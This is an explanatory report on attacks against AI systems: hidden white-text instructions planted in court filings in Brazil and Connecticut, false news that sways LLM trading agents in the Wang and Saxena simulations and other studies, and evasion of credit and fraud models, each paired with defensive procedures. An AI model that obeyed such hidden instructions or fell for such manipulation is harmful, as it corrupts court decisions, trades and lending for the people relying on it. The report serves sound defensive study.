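Six days before that ruling, another lawyer had signed an appeal to the labour court for the state of Bahia. Its last page contained an instruction in white text, just below the lawyer's details, for the software to grant every request in the appeal. According to the Bahia court's ruling, Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região's *Processo nº 0000906-32.2025.5.05.0007*, Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" but highlighted only the end of it. Staff found the rest of the instruction by pasting the text into Microsoft Word.

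The judge who wrote the ruling said she had ignored the command completely. The court fined the lawyer 10 percent of the claim's updated value plus R$30,000, and reported the case to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judge had wanted to fine the client as well, but her two colleagues outvoted her because the client had played no part.

The client won overtime pay that the lower court had refused. The judges cited the witnesses' testimony as the basis for the award, and nothing suggests that the command influenced them. Still, someone who knew only the result couldn't tell whether the judges had relied on the evidence or on a contaminated draft.

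### The higher courts

The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, opened an internal investigation on 20 May. It announced that month that it would map attempts to hide commands in filings, as a basis for procedural sanctions and for administrative and criminal inquiries. By 11 November it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, Bonin reported. Luis Felipe Salomão, a judge of the court, said that all the systems it uses day to day have barriers against this kind of fraud. If those barriers worked, the commands had no effect, but the court is vouching for its own systems.

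The first case in Brazil's Supreme Court concerned a civil servant who had lost her post in a dispute over the order of appointments. Her lawyer's filing contained two identical hidden passages of more than 400 words, under a heading that described them as strong arguments for granting the appeal. They set out her case and suggested the outcome. The court's technology department alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin, who said he doesn't use AI to analyse cases, so there was apparently no AI output to change. The lawyer admitted hiding the text, said his client knew nothing about it, and said he had acted out of distress that lower courts had not considered his argument.

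Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage, when voting opened on 25 September. Zanin also referred the lawyer to the bar and federal prosecutors. The article was published that day, so it does not give a final result.

Less than a week later, Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 for hidden commands in a petition (Pontes, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, 2026). In June, the bar in the state of Rondônia provisionally suspended from practice a lawyer under investigation for the same technique (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026).

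### The Connecticut filing

A man representing himself sued New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026, he filed documents with instructions scattered through them in white, 3-point type. The instructions told any AI model to agree with the filing.

Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that someone at the court found the hidden instructions without detection software, after noticing that two filings had more white space than the plaintiff's others. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have changed any output there. Judge Walter Spader Jr. responded with a 14-page sanctions decision. He objected to a second, secret message that the other side could not see or answer, but not to litigants using AI honestly, which he wrote could help people who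 can't afford a lawyer.

The plaintiff told Koebler that he had been auditing the court. He argued that the hidden text would expose any use of AI by the court and otherwise go unnoticed. But the court found the text without using AI, so the discovery revealed nothing about its software. His later filings included hidden jokes and a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants scene.

### Why nobody knows how many succeeded

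In the labour court and Connecticut cases, someone noticed the hidden text before it did any known harm. When a hidden command works, the summary looks ordinary, so nobody has a reason to paste the brief into Word. The known cases therefore leave out the successful attempts, which matter most.

Hidden instructions in a filing can also go unnoticed for months. In May 2026, a São Paulo court found a hidden paragraph in a petition that a lawyer had filed against a bank in 2025. The paragraph contained instructions for any AI agent to grant free legal aid and urgent relief, and to have the defendant served. The court credits supervised use of its own AI tools for the discovery, Tavares reported, but those tools evidently didn't catch the paragraph when the petition arrived.

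Most of the known attempts were also crude. Lerer points out in *When Text Became a Weapon* that changing the font colour was enough to reveal the Parauapebas command, but nobody knows whether lawyers are using methods that are harder to detect. The STJ's count is also hard to interpret without the total number of filings, since forty hidden commands would be alarming in a few thousand filings but rare in several million.

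Brazilian judges have had little legal reason to measure how hidden instructions affect court software. In Parauapebas, the judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the command worked. This rule makes it easier to punish lawyers, but it also lets a court close the case without finding out what its software would have done.

A court could test whether a hidden passage affected an AI summary by having the same model summarize the filing many times, with and without the passage. If the model left out the employer's main argument in 14 of 20 summaries with the passage and 2 of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the passage worked. The court would need the original model, its instructions and its settings, because a newer model may respond differently. The test would cover only filings in which someone had already found hidden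 text.

### A procedure for incoming filings

On 9 June 2026, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, unanimously approved guidance on hidden commands. Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) also endorses Proseg-IA, a programme for protecting judicial AI from manipulation. Its measures amount to a procedure:

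1. **Treat every filing as untrusted data.** The software labels briefs, exhibits, metadata and OCR text as outside material before the model receives them.
2. **Keep the formatting.** For each passage, it stores the font size, colour, contrast with the background, position on the page, layer and opacity, along with the document and page.
3. **Separate visible text from suspicious text.** The model works mainly from what a person would see in normal reading. White or tiny text, hidden layers, comments and unusual metadata go into a second group.
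4. **Set the suspicious text aside and log it.** The software keeps the passage, records why it was set aside and lets a person review it. The court also notes the discovery in the case file so that the parties know.
5. **Restrict the form of the answer.** A summary may contain only certain fields, such as the main facts, requests, legal grounds, disputed points and uncertainties.
6. **Tie each statement to a page.** Staff or software can then check whether the filing supports it.
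7. **Filter the output.** Ordinary software looks for passwords, confidential data and wording that the tool has no business producing, such as "I grant the request" in a summary.

The Council prefers that the first four steps run in a separate system from the model that writes the answer. These steps matter most because they can keep a command from reaching the model. In the Bahia appeal, the stored colour would show that the last sentence was white text on a white background, so the software would move it to the second group and the model would summarise the appeal without it. If the software had kept only the characters, the sentence would look like any other line.

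Deleting the sentence would protect the model just as well, but it would destroy evidence. The judge might need the sentence to sanction the lawyer, and a technician might need it to check for similar text in other filings. If the sentence is legitimate, deleting it might also remove something a party was entitled to have considered.

The later steps limit the damage if a command gets through. A fixed form leaves less room for a model to add a recommendation, and page references expose statements that the filing doesn't support. Filtering the output is more limited. If a summariser followed the Bahia command, it might write that it grants the appeal, and a filter could block that. But Galileu also helps draft decisions, where those words are normal.

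The Conselho Nacional de Justiça acknowledges that output filtering is necessary but not sufficient, because a summary can look impartial and still reflect a hidden instruction. Suppose a summary fills in every field correctly and cites a real page for each statement, but leaves out the employer's best witness. It contains no forbidden words or false statements, so it passes the last three steps. An extra check could be to list the pages the summary never cites. If all six pages of that witness's testimony are on the list, a clerk would know to check them. The list could be long, though, because many pages are irrelevant.

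### How far courts have put this into practice

The note recommends these measures but does not require them. The Council worried that demanding everything at once would strain budgets and lead courts to comply only on paper, so it set out three levels. The first covers documentation, logs, human supervision and basic output controls, the second adds the separation of suspicious text, and the third adds adversarial testing. A court could therefore adopt every first-level measure and still pass hidden white text to its model.

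There don't appear to be any public figures on how many courts have reached each level. The Council wants to collect this information through Sinapses, its national register of judicial AI systems, which would record whether each tool sets suspicious text aside.

The evidence so far is mixed. Galileu was already detecting and blocking some hidden text before the note appeared. Sagin found no public evidence that LexIA, the tool used by Mato Grosso's state court, separates visible from hidden text, and concluded that courts relied mostly on human review and logs. In July, Acre's state judiciary considered adopting guidance from Minas Gerais, according to CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026). That guidance, by CIJMG (2026), describes the judge's own conduct when using AI as the most effective barrier. This places a heavy burden on judges, who can't see hidden text and can review an AI summary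 well only if they have access to its sources and any warnings.

Older systems may make the second step difficult. Codex, the Council's national repository, held about 3.6 billion court documents in 2023, according to Sagin, all converted to plain text. Searching them could find phrases addressed to AI, but plain text doesn't preserve the colour or position that would show whether anyone had hidden them, so a court has to check the original file. Courts that convert filings to plain text as a security measure, as guidance from Rondônia's state court recommends, should keep the originals for the same reason.

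Judges can also bypass the protected tool by uploading a brief to a public chatbot. The day after the Parauapebas ruling, the STJ's technology committee discussed hidden commands and the need for rules on outside AI tools. An internal group was already drafting those rules, according to the STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026).

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose 1 filing in 10,000 carries a hidden instruction. A detector catches 99 percent of them and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures are invented, but a vendor could truthfully advertise such a detector as 99 percent accurate. In a million filings, it would produce these results:

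| | Hidden instruction | No hidden instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are real, or about 1 in 100. If a clerk spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes about 337 hours, or 3.4 hours for each real case. A court that fined lawyers based on the alert alone would fine about a hundred innocent lawyers for every guilty one.

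Catching more attacks would hardly change this. Even if a detector caught all 100, only about 1 in 100 of its flags would be real, because the false alarms come from the other 999,900 filings. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, which is also the share of filings that contain an attack.

A second test can help. Suppose it confirms 95 percent of the real cases and 2 percent of the false alarms. About 94 real cases and 200 false ones remain, so nearly a third of the flags are now real. But the two tests together miss 6 of the 100 attacks instead of 1, and the gain will be smaller if the same odd formatting confuses both tests.

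Searching where attacks are more common also helps. If 1 in 100 filings from a group contains hidden instructions, half of the original detector's flags are correct. A court might therefore begin with other filings by a lawyer it has already caught hiding instructions.

The second test could look at the wording, for instance whether a hidden passage addresses an AI or gives an order. This would probably catch the Bahia sentence but might miss the first Supreme Court filing, where the hidden passages were largely legal argument. Software should therefore set aside all unexplained hidden text and use the wording only to decide which passages a person reviews first.

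### Innocent hidden text

Many ordinary files contain invisible text. When an office scans a contract, its software often places an invisible layer of text over the image to make it searchable. A detector that flagged all invisible text would flag much of a court's scanned evidence, and removing the layer could leave the model with no text to read.

| Hidden text | Common innocent reason | Useful check |
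|---|---|---|
| Invisible layer over a scanned page | Makes the scan searchable | Run OCR on the picture and compare the words |
| White letters | Heading on a dark background | Compare the letters with the colour behind them |
| Words under a black box | Careless redaction | Keep them from the model and alert a person |
| Description attached to an image | Helps blind readers | Compare the description with the image |
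| Hidden rows or old comments | Working notes | Show them to the reviewer |

The first check also works on documents that nobody scanned. The software makes a picture of each page, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the text it extracted directly. If OCR misreads 1 percent of a 12,000-word brief, about 120 words won't match, but most will be isolated. In the Bahia appeal, seven words in a row would be missing from the OCR version. A rule that flags five or more consecutive missing words would catch that sentence and ignore most random errors. It would still raise false alarms around stamps and handwriting, where errors cluster, and it would miss a single hidden "not".

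A real hidden command doesn't prove that the person who signed the document knew about it. Law firms reuse templates, so one person's addition may appear in many colleagues' filings. When the São Paulo court asked about the petition against the bank, the law firm said that many people helped prepare its documents and that it was investigating where the text came from. The firm has a reason to say this, but it could be true. The version history of the firm's template would be better evidence of who added the text than the signature on the petition.

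### Persuasion in plain sight

A lawyer can also try to sway a model with visible text. For example, a brief might include a neutral-sounding "summary of the case" that repeats one side's view, in the hope that the model will copy it. Filters for hidden text cannot catch this. In the tests on Chinese criminal cases described earlier, adding a single sentence of opinion sharply lowered models' accuracy.

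Lawyers have always written summaries that they hope judges will adopt, and opposing lawyers can read and answer any that are visible. An open command to an AI system is easier to condemn, but most attempts to influence one would probably be less obvious. A ban on wording that influences models would be nearly impossible to apply, because all argument is meant to influence its reader, human or AI.

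A court can reduce the effect by having the model summarise each side's filings separately, with the same fields and at about the same length, and then list the points on which the sides disagree. This prevents one party's summary from becoming the summary of the whole case. It doesn't help when only one side has filed, as in Parauapebas, or when one side's lawyer writes better.

### Loan files, invoices and due diligence

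In two of the Brazilian cases, the defendants were banks. In Minas Gerais, all 20 pages of an appeal contained a hidden command for a chatbot to favour the claimant over Banco BMG. Tavares reported that the bank's law firm found the text and told the court, and that the judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. Litigation has a useful safeguard because each side has a reason to examine the other's documents. In lending, only the lender has a reason to look for hidden text in an applicant's bank statement.

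A lender can use the same procedure before a model summarises a borrower's file. Suppose a bank statement contains a hidden instruction to leave out missed payments. The screening software sets the instruction aside. Ordinary software then counts the missed payments from the transactions and enters the number in a required field of the summary, so a hidden instruction can't change it. The screening doesn't detect forged transactions, though.

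Hidden text in an invoice may be a number instead of an instruction. A manager sees the supplier's real account number on the page and approves the invoice, while the extraction software picks up a different account number from an invisible layer. Comparing an image of the page with the extracted text exposes the difference. The company should also require the account number to match the one in its supplier records, which protects it even if the comparison fails. If an AI agent can make payments, the company also needs to limit the agent's tools.

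When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers may use AI to search thousands of the seller's contracts for problem clauses, such as one that lets a customer leave if the owner changes. Hidden text in a contract could instruct the model to report that it contains no such clause. Requiring page references does little to prevent this, because the model has no page to cite when it reports that a clause is absent. The lawyers can also run a keyword search on the visible text and read any contract where the search finds likely wording but the model reports nothing. The search will miss clauses with unusual wording.

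False alarms are easier to manage at this scale. In 5,000 contracts, a 1 percent false-positive rate produces about 50 false flags, which a junior lawyer can probably check in a day. The seller's spreadsheets may add many more, because hidden rows and comments are common in financial models. The reviewer should keep each suspicious file in its original format, since converting it could remove the evidence that someone hid the text.

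## Verifying news before a trading system acts on it

A false news report can mislead a trading system even if it contains no hidden text or instructions, so the screening that courts use for filings won't catch it. False reports moved share prices long before language models could trade, and two old hoaxes show how little time there is to check a report.

### Emulex and the Associated Press

In August 2000, a 23-year-old named Mark Jakob bet against Emulex, a Californian technology company. He sold 3,000 borrowed shares at an average of about $80, hoping to buy them back for less, according to a complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed that month. The price rose to $113, and he faced a loss of about $100,000. On 24 August, claiming to act for Emulex, he emailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had recently worked. The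 release said that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, the company was lowering its reported earnings and the SEC was investigating.

Internet Wire sent out a fake press release about Emulex, and news services including Bloomberg and Dow Jones republished it, according to E-Commerce Times' *Arrest Made in High-Tech Stock Hoax*. In the next 16 minutes, investors traded 2.3 million shares and the price fell by almost $61, according to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*. Emulex temporarily lost $2.2 billion in market value. Nasdaq halted trading, and the shares mostly recovered once the company denied the claims. Mark Jakob, who wrote the release, pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2000, according to the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001).

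At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone who had broken into the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama, KQED reported. Nearly every US market fell within three minutes. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in the Daily Maverick. The AP issued a correction at 1:12 p.m. (Associated Press, 2013), and prices quickly recovered.

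Computers probably sped up the market's fall after the false tweet. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that news-scanning algorithms treated the tweet as true. The effect began to wear off when traders questioned the tweet, according to The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013). An agent that trades alone has no human traders to question the news, so its designers have to build in a way to check it.

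### Why a lie needs no instruction

A false report can manipulate a trading agent without overriding the operator's instructions, whereas a prompt injection has to override them. This is because the operator has already told the agent to act on news. If the agent reads a false report that police have arrested a company's chief executive and sells the shares, it is responding to the news as its designers intended.

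A false report could use the same words as a true one, so the system has to check who sent the report, what other reporters have found, or how the market is behaving.

### Ten thousand simulated decisions

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena measured how often false reports change a trading agent's decisions. They built a compact agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent received prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and recent news, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The attacker could only post text that reached the news feed. The tests covered about 10,000 decisions, all in simulated trading.

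An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares the agent would have chosen without it. This broad definition includes changes that made the owner money. Random variation doesn't explain the results, though. The agent made the same choice in all 150 repeat runs without an attack, and 95 percent of the successful attacks changed the action itself.

The researchers tried five ways of corrupting the news:

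| What the attacker posts | Example | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The chief executive is under arrest | 79.1% |
| A false indicator panel | Invented technical readings that point to a rise | 64.8% |
| False agreement | Several sources that all reach one conclusion | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few indicators, with advice to use only those | 52.5% |
| A false mood | Opinion has turned against the stock | 50.7% |

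These averaged 62 percent, compared with 14 percent for prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Some of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have, and excluding them raises the figure to 16 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the selected-evidence posts also told the agent what to do. Plain false facts, which contained no instruction, worked best.

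Two short false posts changed the trading system's decision on all 15 stocks every time. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Adding up to 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken a false report's effect on the three stocks tested, although none of those headlines contradicted it. Posts that named the wrong company worked only 7 percent of the time, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each target.

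The researchers also compared seven kinds of faked event. Regulatory and legal news changed the most decisions (67 percent), followed by news about executives, insiders or short sellers (64 percent), takeovers and other corporate actions (58 percent), unusual market activity (54 percent), economic and political news (49 percent), earnings and analysts' opinions (46 percent), and vague talk about a stock's momentum (26 percent). Across all seven, 87 percent of the changes went in the direction the attacker intended.

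Small changes in wording sometimes had a large effect. Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from one false report of an arrest cut its success rate from 100 percent to 0, even though the claim stayed the same. That result comes from five runs on one stock, so it may not hold widely. Even if it does, it wouldn't help defenders much, because attackers can keep the source and the urgency, and a filter that removed them would also hide real breaking news.

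### When the agent is easiest to sway

The effect of false data varied widely with what the agent would otherwise have done. A false indicator panel changed 91 percent of decisions to hold but only 12 percent of decisions to buy, probably because the real indicators already supported buying. False facts changed 69 percent of decisions to hold and all decisions to buy. Each stock fell into only one of these groups on the test day, so some other difference between the stocks may explain part of the gap.

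The attacks changed nothing when the agent already owned shares. This doesn't show that the agent was safe, because it was going to sell those shares anyway, so a false report that prompted a sale couldn't count as a change. The attacks' average success rate was 70 percent with an aggressive trading setting and 28 percent with a cautious one, but the cautious setting gave almost no protection on stocks the agent was about to buy.

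### Newer models and teams of agents

In most of these tests, the false item carried a label marking it as adversarial. Wang and Saxena repeated some of the attacks on other models. With GPT-4o-mini and three of the others, they also presented the false item as an ordinary headline.

| Model | Five strong attacks, labelled | Twelve faked events, labelled | Same events, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
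| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 45% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not tested | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune to the false facts when they were labelled, but not when the label was removed. GPT-5 was tested only on labelled items, so the 45 percent of its decisions that changed may understate the effect in a real news feed. The false facts changed none of its decisions on the two stocks it would otherwise have held, but changed between a third and all of its decisions on the other three.

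These figures are a weak guide to the best agents of late 2026. The newest models in the table, from Anthropic and Google, were tested on only three stocks and twelve events that had worked well on the small OpenAI model. None of the current leading models were tested. The test agent also had no tools, whereas a modern agent could search for other coverage or open a regulator's filing before it traded. Without such a search, even a much better model can't tell from one headline whether an arrest took place last night.

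Splitting the work among several agents helped in some arrangements. On eight stocks, the single agent changed its decision 75 percent of the time. A chain of a news analyst, a risk reviewer and a trader reduced this to 28 percent. The rate was 9 percent in a hierarchical design, where three analysts reported separately to an aggregator that passed a combined assessment to the trader. When three analysts debated as equals for two rounds, the rate was 74 percent, because the discussion made the false claim look like a consensus.

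In every run, at least one analyst's output still contained the false claim. The hierarchical design worked because its trader did not act on a hedged summary. But the researchers didn't test the design with true reports of arrests or takeovers, so it might not act on those either, which would be a serious fault in a system built to trade on news.

False news that changes a trade does not necessarily cause a loss, because the result depends on how the market moves. In a two-month simulation on six stocks, each false item led to about $16,000 of trading in an account with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowing power. Repeated false good news left the accounts an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost them $309.

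### What other trading tests found

Three other studies found that altered news changes trades and affects profit just as erratically. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two agents on about 100 stocks over one month. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6 percent with real news, 7.8 percent with no news and 5.3 percent with fake news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.8 percent with fake news. *TradeTrap* describes this as close to the agent's normal result, but other tables in the paper list its normal return as about 1 percent, so the comparison can't show whether fixed steps protect an agent.

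Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, made subtle edits to real news about Bitcoin, such as changing a figure or the cause of a price move. They also altered a trading agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Over 60 trading days in 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's decisions (27 percent) but barely affected its return. That rate is much lower than Wang and Saxena's, even though the attacker had more power, because nobody could alter the agent's instructions just by posting online.

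In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines about one stock on a single day of a 14-month simulation. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, so that the software didn't recognise the company. The other added invisible bad news. With FinBERT, a small financial language model, the system normally earned 19.2 percent. The two attacks reduced that return by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, and by 17.7 points in the worst case. But altering headlines about another stock one day later raised the return by 4.6 points. One changed trade can redirect all the later ones, so the averages are more informative than the worst case.

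These invisible edits are easier to stop than a believable false story. A filter that restored the original letters stopped the look-alike version of the attack in under a tenth of a second per headline, though attackers can find other look-alikes. Firms that collect their own news should add such a filter themselves, because none of the four popular web-scraping tools that Rizvani and colleagues examined replaced look-alike letters, and only one removed hidden text.

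### Authenticated feeds

The simplest check on false news is to let only certain channels trigger an order. A news agency's subscription feed can arrive over a connection that proves who sent it, and software can look up a company's filing on the SEC's website. This check would have kept a system from trading on the AP hoax because, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, the false report never appeared on AP's news wire. It would not have worked for the Emulex hoax if the system trusted Internet Wire, which really did send the release.

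Authentication is also slow, because real news often appears first in unofficial sources. A US company generally has four business days to file a report that its chief executive has left, and by then the price has usually moved. Wang and Saxena add that the infrastructure for companies to sign all their announcements doesn't exist yet. A reasonable compromise is to let the system search for confirmation of an unverified post but not trade on it.

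The system should save each headline's source, arrival time and raw code, and an image of how it looked on the page, as Rizvani and colleagues advise news suppliers to do. It should also record which headlines each decision used, as a legal tool should record the rulings behind each answer. Research systems rarely do this, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents.

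### Confirmation by independent outlets

A rule that required three outlets to carry a story could have approved the Emulex release, since Internet Wire, Bloomberg and Dow Jones all ran it. They had one source between them. Software should therefore count origins instead of articles:

1. Find the source that each article cites.
2. Group the articles that rely on the same release, post or agency report, or that share long passages of text.
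3. Count each group once, and only if it includes an outlet on a list fixed in advance.
4. Require at least one group to have its own evidence, such as a statement from the company, the police or a court.

Suppose ten articles report an arrest. Seven repeat a press release, two cite one of those seven, and one quotes a police spokesman. The ten articles have two origins, the press release and the spokesman, and only the police statement confirms the arrest. Tracing articles to their origins fails when outlets reword their sources heavily or don't credit them. The fixed list of sources matters because an attacker can invent any number of sources, and false agreement of this kind changed 62 percent of decisions in Wang and Saxena's main test.

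Waiting for confirmation gives up much of the profit from true news. In an invented example, acting at once on a true report earns 2 percent, acting after confirmation earns 0.5 percent, and acting on a false report loses 3 percent. Waiting is more profitable only if more than a third of such reports are false. If acting on a false report would lose 30 percent, waiting is more profitable even if only 1 in 20 is false. Losses that large can happen. Anyone who sold Emulex at its low of $43 gave up more than half of what the shares were worth a week later. A firm also can't rely on the past share of false reports, because an attacker chooses when to strike.

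### Comparison with price and volume

If a report says that a company collapsed an hour ago, but its shares are trading normally, the report is probably false. Liu and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea by giving their agent a summary of recent price history. With the summary, the attack changed 11 of the 60 decisions instead of 16. This is encouraging, but a difference of five decisions in one simulation is weak evidence that the summary helps.

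Checking a report against market prices fails once enough other traders believe a false report. In both hoaxes, prices fell almost immediately, so a system that looked to the market for confirmation would have found it. A system should therefore treat a calm market as a reason to doubt a dramatic report, without treating falling prices as confirmation. This rule can also make it doubt true news, because the market is still calm in the first seconds after the news breaks, when a fast trader hopes to profit.

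A trading system must receive prices and news by separate routes. Yan and colleagues took over a tool that supplied both, then sent their agent false prices with matching social media posts. The agent bought Microsoft and Apple shares that falsely appeared to be discounted by about 60 percent.

### Delays for large orders

A system can trade a small amount on an unverified report and wait for confirmation before trading the rest. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, if ordinary software had limited trades on such reports to 10 percent of the account, each false item would have caused $2,000 of trading instead of $16,000. The limit has to apply to all unverified reports about a company combined, or ten posts would trigger ten small orders.

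A fixed delay is less reliable than waiting for confirmation. A ten-minute delay would have been enough for the AP hoax, which the agency corrected in five minutes. But in the Emulex hoax the price fell for about 16 minutes, so a sell order held for ten would have gone through well into the fall. The system should release a large order only when the news is confirmed, and cancel it if confirmation doesn't arrive within a set time.

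With this limit, the system misses most of the profit from true news that breaks suddenly. The limit also protects only the account it applies to. If thousands of agents act on the same post, their small orders could still move the price, so markets also need other protections, such as trading halts.

### Stricter rules for vulnerable positions

Software can test whether a single report is deciding a trade by running the agent twice, once with the report and once without it. If the decision changes, the report needs confirmation. The test requires an extra model call. It will also flag important true news, so it can only select which reports to check.

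The second run also shows what the agent was planning, and the rules can depend on that. If it was going to hold, the system should ignore any technical indicators quoted in the news and calculate its own from the price feed, since false indicator panels worked best against an agent that planned to hold. If it was about to buy, an unconfirmed report of an arrest might postpone the purchase but should not trigger a sale, because selling on a false report can cause a large loss, while postponing gives up a possible gain. The evidence for these rules comes from one simple agent, so a firm should repeat the test on its own agent before using them.

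### Automated advice for retail clients

The same lies can reach ordinary investors through automated advisers. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Other clients only ask an automated adviser what to do, then place the order themselves.

Waiting costs long-term savers much less than it costs a fast trader. Suppose acting immediately on a true report would earn someone saving for retirement just 0.1 percentage points more than waiting, while acting on a false one would cost 3 percent. Waiting is then the better choice if at least about 1 report in 30 is false. An adviser for long-term savers can therefore refuse to base any recommendation on unconfirmed news, a rule that would be too strict for a trading desk.

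The adviser should tell the client where a report came from, when it appeared and whether anyone has confirmed it independently. It shouldn't treat the client's message as confirmation, because a frightened client may be repeating the same false report. If the client still wants to sell, the adviser can suggest selling a small part now and deciding about the rest after the company responds. Limits on order size should reflect the client's savings, since a $16,000 order may be trivial for a fund but most of what a client owns.

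Advisers that serve many clients also need to check a report centrally before it affects any recommendation. Otherwise one false post could produce the same bad advice for thousands of people. A single check takes less work than thousands of separate ones, but if it wrongly approves a report, every client gets the bad advice.

Brokers have less control when a client connects an outside agent. The broker receives the order but usually not the news behind it, so it can't check the source or look for independent confirmation. It can still compare the order with the client's usual trading and delay an unusually large one. It can also ask the client to approve the order, though a client who has read the same false report may well approve it.

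## Protecting credit, fraud and identity checks from crafted inputs

A credit model often relies on figures that only the applicant supplies, such as income, whereas a trading system can look for a second report of the same event. An applicant can adjust these figures until the model approves the loan, and a fraudster can adjust the details of a payment until it is accepted. This is called evasion, and it leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning the labels used to retrain it.

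### How a score becomes a decision

A scoring model receives a set of values, called features, for each application or payment. Credit features might include income, debts and missed payments, while fraud features might include the payment amount, the merchant's country and the number of payments that day. The model combines these features into a score, which determines whether the application or payment passes the threshold.

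*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a successful evasion. The model must misclassify the altered record, the altered record must obey the rules of valid data, and the cost of the change must stay within the attacker's budget. The attacker can change only the features they control.

A hypothetical lender starts every applicant at 600 points. It adds 1 point for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 1 for each percentage point of the credit card limit in use, and subtracts 40 for each payment missed in the past two years. It approves anyone with at least 550. An applicant who earns $42,000, owes $7,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, and has missed one payment scores 600 + 42 − 70 − 40 = 532, which is 18 points short.

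| What the applicant does | Change in the features | New score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off $1,800 from wages | Card use falls to 52% | 550 | Lower |
| Has the card limit raised to $13,500 | Card use falls to 52% | 550 | About the same |
| Claims to earn $60,000 | Stated income rises by $18,000 | 550 | The same |

The applicant can't change the missed payment, because the lender gets that record from a credit bureau. The model can't distinguish between paying off debt, raising the credit limit and stating a false income, but the lender should treat them differently. Paying off debt makes the borrower safer, so the score should reward it. Raising the limit is lawful and every figure is true, but the debt is as large as before, so the lender should fix the feature, perhaps by scoring the balance in dollars rather than as a share of the credit limit. Stating a false income is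 fraud, and the lender can detect it only with evidence from outside the form.

### Why attacks on images don't carry over directly

Zeng and colleagues divide attacks on financial AI into seventeen subtypes, grouped by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. Six corrupt training and four are forms of evasion. The other seven target systems in daily operation and consist of four kinds of prompt injection and three kinds of deepfake (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate a person).

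In the simplest form of evasion, an attacker edits a few well-chosen inputs. A single-step attack shifts all the features at once in the direction that most increases the model's error. An optimisation-based attack usually takes many small steps and keeps the result within set limits. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker develops the altered input on a substitute model and then uses it against the real one.

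Researchers developed many of these methods on images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Financial records are less flexible. A loan's purpose can be "car" or "medical" but nothing in between, and an applicant can't edit a credit bureau's records. A company that inflates its profit also has to adjust other figures so that its accounts balance. Zeng and colleagues describe a simulation by Raff and colleagues in which an attacker with access to the model's internals tried to inflate profit in this way while lowering a standard fraud score. The attacker achieved both aims about half the time. *FraudBench* (2026), a test suite for fraud and credit models, treats altered records that break such rules as unrealistic.

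Card fraud differs from image attacks in other ways, some of which help the attacker. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out that investigators see only the few payments that software flags, so a fraudulent payment doesn't need to look normal to a person. But the fraudster usually doesn't know the card's history, which the model uses, and each attempt is a real payment that may get the card blocked if it fails. Banks also retrain their models, so a pattern that works in March may fail in April, though a fast attacker may have finished by then. Lunghi and colleagues built an attack that learns from whether each payment is accepted or blocked, and found it effective on three datasets despite these limits.

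### Three experiments

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, attacked a simple card-fraud model whose internals they knew. They used 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92 to 56 percent. They then tried 36 altered payments on a second, quite different model, and 34 fooled it too.

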